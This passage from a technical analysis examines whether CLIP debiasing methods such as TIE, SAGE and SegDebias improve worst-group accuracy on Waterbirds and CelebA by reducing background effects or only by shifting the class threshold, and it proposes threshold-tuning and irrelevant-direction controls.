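For ViT-L/14, TIE reduced the offset towards "landbird" from at least 0.6 to at most about 0.3, if the averages weight each group by its share of the test set. It almost certainly reduced the background effect too. Moving the threshold alone could have produced the 78.8% only if the original classifier had been right on about 98% of landbirds on water. Given the original average, its accuracy on waterbirds on water would then have been at most 35%, barely above the 32% for waterbirds on land.

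TIE needs the true background of every test image. TIE\* instead predicts it with CLIP by comparing the image with the two background prompts, and a wrong prediction shifts the embedding in the wrong direction. On ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy is 17 points lower with predicted backgrounds than with true ones. *SAGE* reports worse failures of TIE\* on AltCLIP, where worst-group accuracy fell from 37.2% to 21.0% on Waterbirds and from 80.2% to 48.6% on CelebA.

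### SAGE: choosing the most decisive prompt

*SAGE* starts from 80 general templates, such as "a blurry photo of a [CLASS]" and "a tattoo of a [CLASS]". For each image, it computes the gap between the highest and lowest class similarity under each template, then classifies the image with the template that has the largest gap. The paper argues that a large gap indicates attention to the class itself. On CelebA, templates with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy.

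With two classes, the rule has a simple form. Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be the image's similarity to the waterbird prompt minus its similarity to the landbird prompt under template *j*. The template with the largest gap is the one with the largest |*s<sub>j</sub>*|, so the method answers "waterbird" exactly when

$$
\max_j s_j+\min_j s_j>0 .
$$

Suppose the templates differ only in their offsets, so that *s<sub>j</sub>* = *s* + *o<sub>j</sub>*. The condition becomes *s* + (max *o<sub>j</sub>* + min *o<sub>j</sub>*)/2 > 0, so the method changes only the threshold. Real templates can also differ in class separation and background effect, but the gap doesn't distinguish between these two differences. A template that makes CLIP predict "landbird" with high confidence because of the trees also has a large gap.

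The paper compares its selected templates with randomly chosen ones. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 27.6% with the baseline prompts, 39.6% with a random template and 47.8% with the selected one, so more than half of the 20-point gain came from dropping the baseline wording. Across five models, the averages were 36.7%, 40.1% and 44.9%, in the same order. For the ResNet-50, random templates did better than the selection rule, at 45.8% against 41.3%.

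*SAGE* also notes that the rule overwhelmingly favours one template within each dataset. For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, the most frequent choice was "a bright photo of a [CLASS]". A single better-worded pair of prompts may therefore produce much of the gain.

### SegDebias: changing the surroundings

SegDebias needs no list of misleading attributes, but someone has to specify the part of the picture that determines the class, such as the bird or the hair. One model finds a box around that part, and another traces its outline. The method then alters the surroundings until their embedding is almost equally similar to both class prompts, puts the bird or hair back, and uses CLIP to classify the result. This balancing can reduce the background effect. It also cancels any general preference for one class that the surroundings cause, so it can change the offset too. Altering the picture may also make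 the bird easier or harder to recognise.

Wu and Cai tested simpler versions of the edit on Waterbirds, with these accuracies in per cent for ViT-L/14:

| Picture given to CLIP | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3 | 84.4 |
| Bird only, background masked out | 56.5 | 88.9 |
| Bird on random noise | 64.3 | 86.2 |
| Full SegDebias | 71.6 | 88.2 |

With the background masked out, a bird's original background should hardly matter, so accuracy should be about the same for the two waterbird groups, and for the two landbird groups. The average then implies about 56% for waterbirds and 98% for landbirds, an offset of about 1.0 towards "landbird" even without a background. In the signal-detection model, moving the threshold could bring both accuracies to about 87%.

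Putting the bird on random noise raised waterbirds to 64% and lowered landbirds to about 92%, roughly halving the offset. Neither the masked picture nor the noise version contains a natural background, so this 8-point gain in the worst group can't come from removing one. Full SegDebias gains another 7 points, so more than half of the total gain comes after the background has been removed. The 11 points between the original and the masked picture don't measure the background's share of the original errors, because masking may itself push CLIP towards "landbird".

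On CelebA, SegDebias raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 81.6%, while average accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The worst group was probably blond men at first. A different group probably had the lowest accuracy afterwards, because no number of correct answers among the 180 blond men rounds to 81.6%, even averaged over Wu and Cai's three runs. Wu and Cai attribute the lower average to blond women, who they say make up 49% of the test set. But blond women make up 12%, and the 49% figure is the share of women without blond hair. If women without blond hair lost accuracy, the edit must have shifted CLIP towards "blond", since reducing the effect of gender would have raised their accuracy.

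### Two controls

An evaluator can test whether a method does more than correct an offset by comparing its worst-group accuracy with the best that the unmodified classifier reaches when only its threshold moves. The evaluator finds this baseline by adding a constant *c* to every score and choosing the *c* that gives the highest worst-group accuracy. In the signal-detection model, this amounts to setting *t* to zero, so the worst-group accuracy becomes Φ((*d* − *b*)/2).

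Choosing *c* requires labelled images, so this is a reference point for comparison rather than a competing zero-shot method. The figures from Lu and colleagues give a rough lower bound on the worst-group accuracy it would achieve for two models on Waterbirds. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the two mismatched groups is initially 31.9% and at least 77.6%, and a threshold that equalises them would give both at least 56%. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 52% for the ResNet-50. The table compares these estimates with the paper's worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

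| CLIP version | Unmodified | Threshold moved (estimate) | RoboShot | TIE\* | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | At least 56 | 45.2 | 61.6 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4 | At least 52 | 26.6 | 34.1 | 53.0 |

For ViT-L/14, moving the threshold would do better than RoboShot, and TIE\* is less than 6 points above the lower bound. TIE is far above the bound, but it uses the true backgrounds. For the ResNet-50, only TIE reaches the bound, and it does so by one point. These estimates assume that the reported averages weight each group by its share of the test set and that scores are equally spread in the two mismatched groups, so actually moving the threshold and measuring the result would give much better evidence.

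None of the four methods' papers reports this control for images. The closest is a text-classification test in which Adila and colleagues compared RoboShot with an existing method for calibrating a model's answers. Calibration alone had higher worst-group accuracy in three of eight cases. In one of them, it reached 77.8%, compared with 60.1% for RoboShot and 60.0% for the unmodified model.

The other control repeats the method with a direction unrelated to the background. If removing "morning" against "evening" raised the score as much as removing "water" against "land", the gain wouldn't be evidence about backgrounds. A random direction would be too easy a comparison because removing it would change almost nothing. In an embedding of 512 numbers, it accounts for only about 1/512 of the squared length of *h* on average. A fairer test would use irrelevant pairs of phrases that overlap with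 *h* about as much as the background phrases do.

The papers on RoboShot and TIE don't report such a test either, though Lu and colleagues tried vaguer words. With "fluid" and "ground" in place of "water" and "land", TIE\* raised ViT-L/14 from 31.9% to 54.0%, about three quarters of the gain from the original words, which raised it to 61.6%. The vaguer words are still somewhat related to the backgrounds, so this result doesn't show how an unrelated pair would perform. The random templates in *SAGE* and the random noise in SegDebias are similar tests for prompts and pixels, and each produced more than half of the gain for ViT-L/14.

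### Does the cause matter to a user?

Adila and colleagues say they aim to add robustness at little or no cost, and that an embedding needn't become fully independent of the background. This is reasonable for someone who needs a classifier to work about equally well on every group. If a method raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 32% to 79%, it makes no difference to that user whether *b* or *t* has changed.

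The reason the score rose matters more when the user's pictures differ from the test set. Correcting an offset towards "landbird" makes the model more accurate on waterbirds and somewhat less accurate on landbirds, on any background. If a user's main problem was that landbirds photographed at lakes were mistaken for waterbirds, this correction would make it worse, whereas reducing the effect of the background would help. A user with a few hundred labelled pictures could also correct an offset directly by moving the threshold, without a language model, a segmentation model or 80 templates.
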